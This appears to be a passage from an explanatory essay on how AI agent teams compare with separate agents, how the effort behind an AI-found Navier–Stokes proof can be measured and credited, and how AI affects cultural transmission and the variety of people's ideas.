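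Long tasks with automatic scoring favour teams much more. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. They compared the score of a team that shared a forum to the best score from the same number of agents working separately. This is Lorge and Solomon's baseline, with a score instead of a pass or fail. On a task that involved classifying nodes in a network, one agent scored 52 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69, and a team of ten scored 79. Teams of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

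The largest gain was in formal mathematics, where agents had to write a proof that a computer could check. A team of ten averaged 23 points out of 100, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19, so by that measure the team was equivalent to more than 100 individuals. The experiments on human groups never showed a gain that large, but they mostly used short puzzles. A formal proof has many steps that a computer can check one by one, and the calculations for pooled skills predicted that collaboration would help most on tasks of that kind.

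Ten separate teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. Agents quickly copied successful solutions. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying helps a small team but makes a large one converge on a single approach, as happened in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups. Ten separate teams also get ten chances at an unusually good result. The evidence on very large teams is thin, though. Each size had only one to five runs, and the forum showed members of these teams only the newest and unread posts.

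Other studies hold time fixed and increase the computation. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce a document-conversion program. One agent passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents passed 51 percent, and eight times as many (1,024) passed 55 percent. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so these results don't give a value for λ, the exponent for returns to extra researchers.

### The Navier–Stokes proof in working years

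The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Multiplying the two gives about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The table compares that figure with other measures of the same effort.

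| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 880,000 |
| The same, in working years | 440 |
| Tokens the agents wrote | 130 billion |
| Working years to type that many tokens at 40 words a minute | about 22,000 |
| Price of the tokens at public rates | about $6.5 million |

The price is based on the programmer Simon Willison's estimate that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The true cost of the unreleased model is unknown, but OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

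We can't tell from either figure, 440 or 22,000 years, how long mathematicians would have needed. An agent-hour is an hour of running time, in which an agent wrote about 148,000 tokens, roughly 50 times as fast as a person types. Some of that text was probably repetition by copies exploring the same idea, and a good mathematician might have rejected many of the ideas without writing anything down. A comparison with one agent would at least show what the group added, but *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that OpenAI attempted no single-agent run, so nobody can calculate how many individuals the group was equivalent to.

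Even as a count of running time, 880,000 is rough. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through, so the group may have started much smaller. Other groups worked on Navier–Stokes too, and the figure leaves out their hours. It also leaves out several other inputs:

- OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups, encouraged them to try different approaches, and passed useful ideas from one group to another.
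- Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, known as the Euler problem. The researchers then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.
- Another model spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.
- The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the model had learned mathematics during training, so they had access to much of what people had written about the equations.

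The last item is by far the hardest to measure, and it became the subject of a public dispute.

### Who did the upstream work?

OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It later connected the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges news of this work led OpenAI to concentrate on forcing, a part of the problem that mathematicians often ignored.

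OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In its own account, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the two Euler results differ because OpenAI's has no outside force. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" this.

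Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, it is unclear how many of Buckmaster and Alpöge's hours should count as upstream work. The rumour contained none of their reasoning, so the hours they spent on it contributed nothing directly to the proof. But the rumour prompted OpenAI to start, and without it the company might have used its computers for something else for months. If the pair's data did reach the model, some of their hours should count, just as a textbook author's would, but OpenAI can't say whether this happened. The pair had also used language models in their work, so part of their contribution depends on what those models learned from other people.

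The expert committee found credits missing from OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Anyone who followed the credits in such a paper to estimate how much work it builds on would get too low a figure.

### Passing knowledge between generations

AI agents can copy one another's work perfectly, but they don't always do so. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) review an experiment in which, over many rounds, each participant chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. Groups of only AI agents began with the most varied stories, but mixed groups of agents and people overtook them in later rounds. The agents discarded most of each story they received, while people kept the characters and the thread of the plot.

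In Muthukrishna and Henrich's terms, the agents had high variance and low fidelity. Stories have no objective score, so the experiment can't show whether they got better over the generations. Wang and colleagues' agents improved on one another's solutions, but only within a 12-hour session. There is still little evidence that AI agents can build up knowledge over many generations by themselves.

There is better evidence that people can inherit knowledge from AI, as they did with the machine players' strategy in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues. The first people to learn from the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in all-human populations, but three generations later the lead had fallen to about 229 points.

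That strategy was also easy to state, since it meant accepting early losses for larger gains later. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions but have not learned from it how to make such predictions themselves, so they would lose the ability without the program. Go is an intermediate case. Professionals changed their opening moves after AlphaGo, but Youngblood and colleagues describe the disruption as modest and short-lived in the context of four centuries of recorded games.

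### Many people using one model

Correlated errors become a problem for human groups too when their members consult the same model. In a study that Youngblood and colleagues review, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people without help was unique. In another study, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with other tools, so the loss of variety was visible only across the whole group.

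In Henrich's model, a skill needs 616 learners to survive if the ratio of α (the typical shortfall in copying) to β (the spread of results) is 7. If everyone's reliance on one AI model halved the spread and changed nothing else, the ratio would rise to 14 and the number of learners needed to about 675,000. But AI help also tends to improve the typical result. If it halved the copying shortfall as well, the ratio would stay at 7 and the skill would still need 616 learners. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for a real craft or science.

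Variety can also fall without AI. Go openings were already becoming more alike before AlphaGo, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. Using several models can restore some variety, and stories became more diverse when GPT and Claude agents worked in the same network. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.
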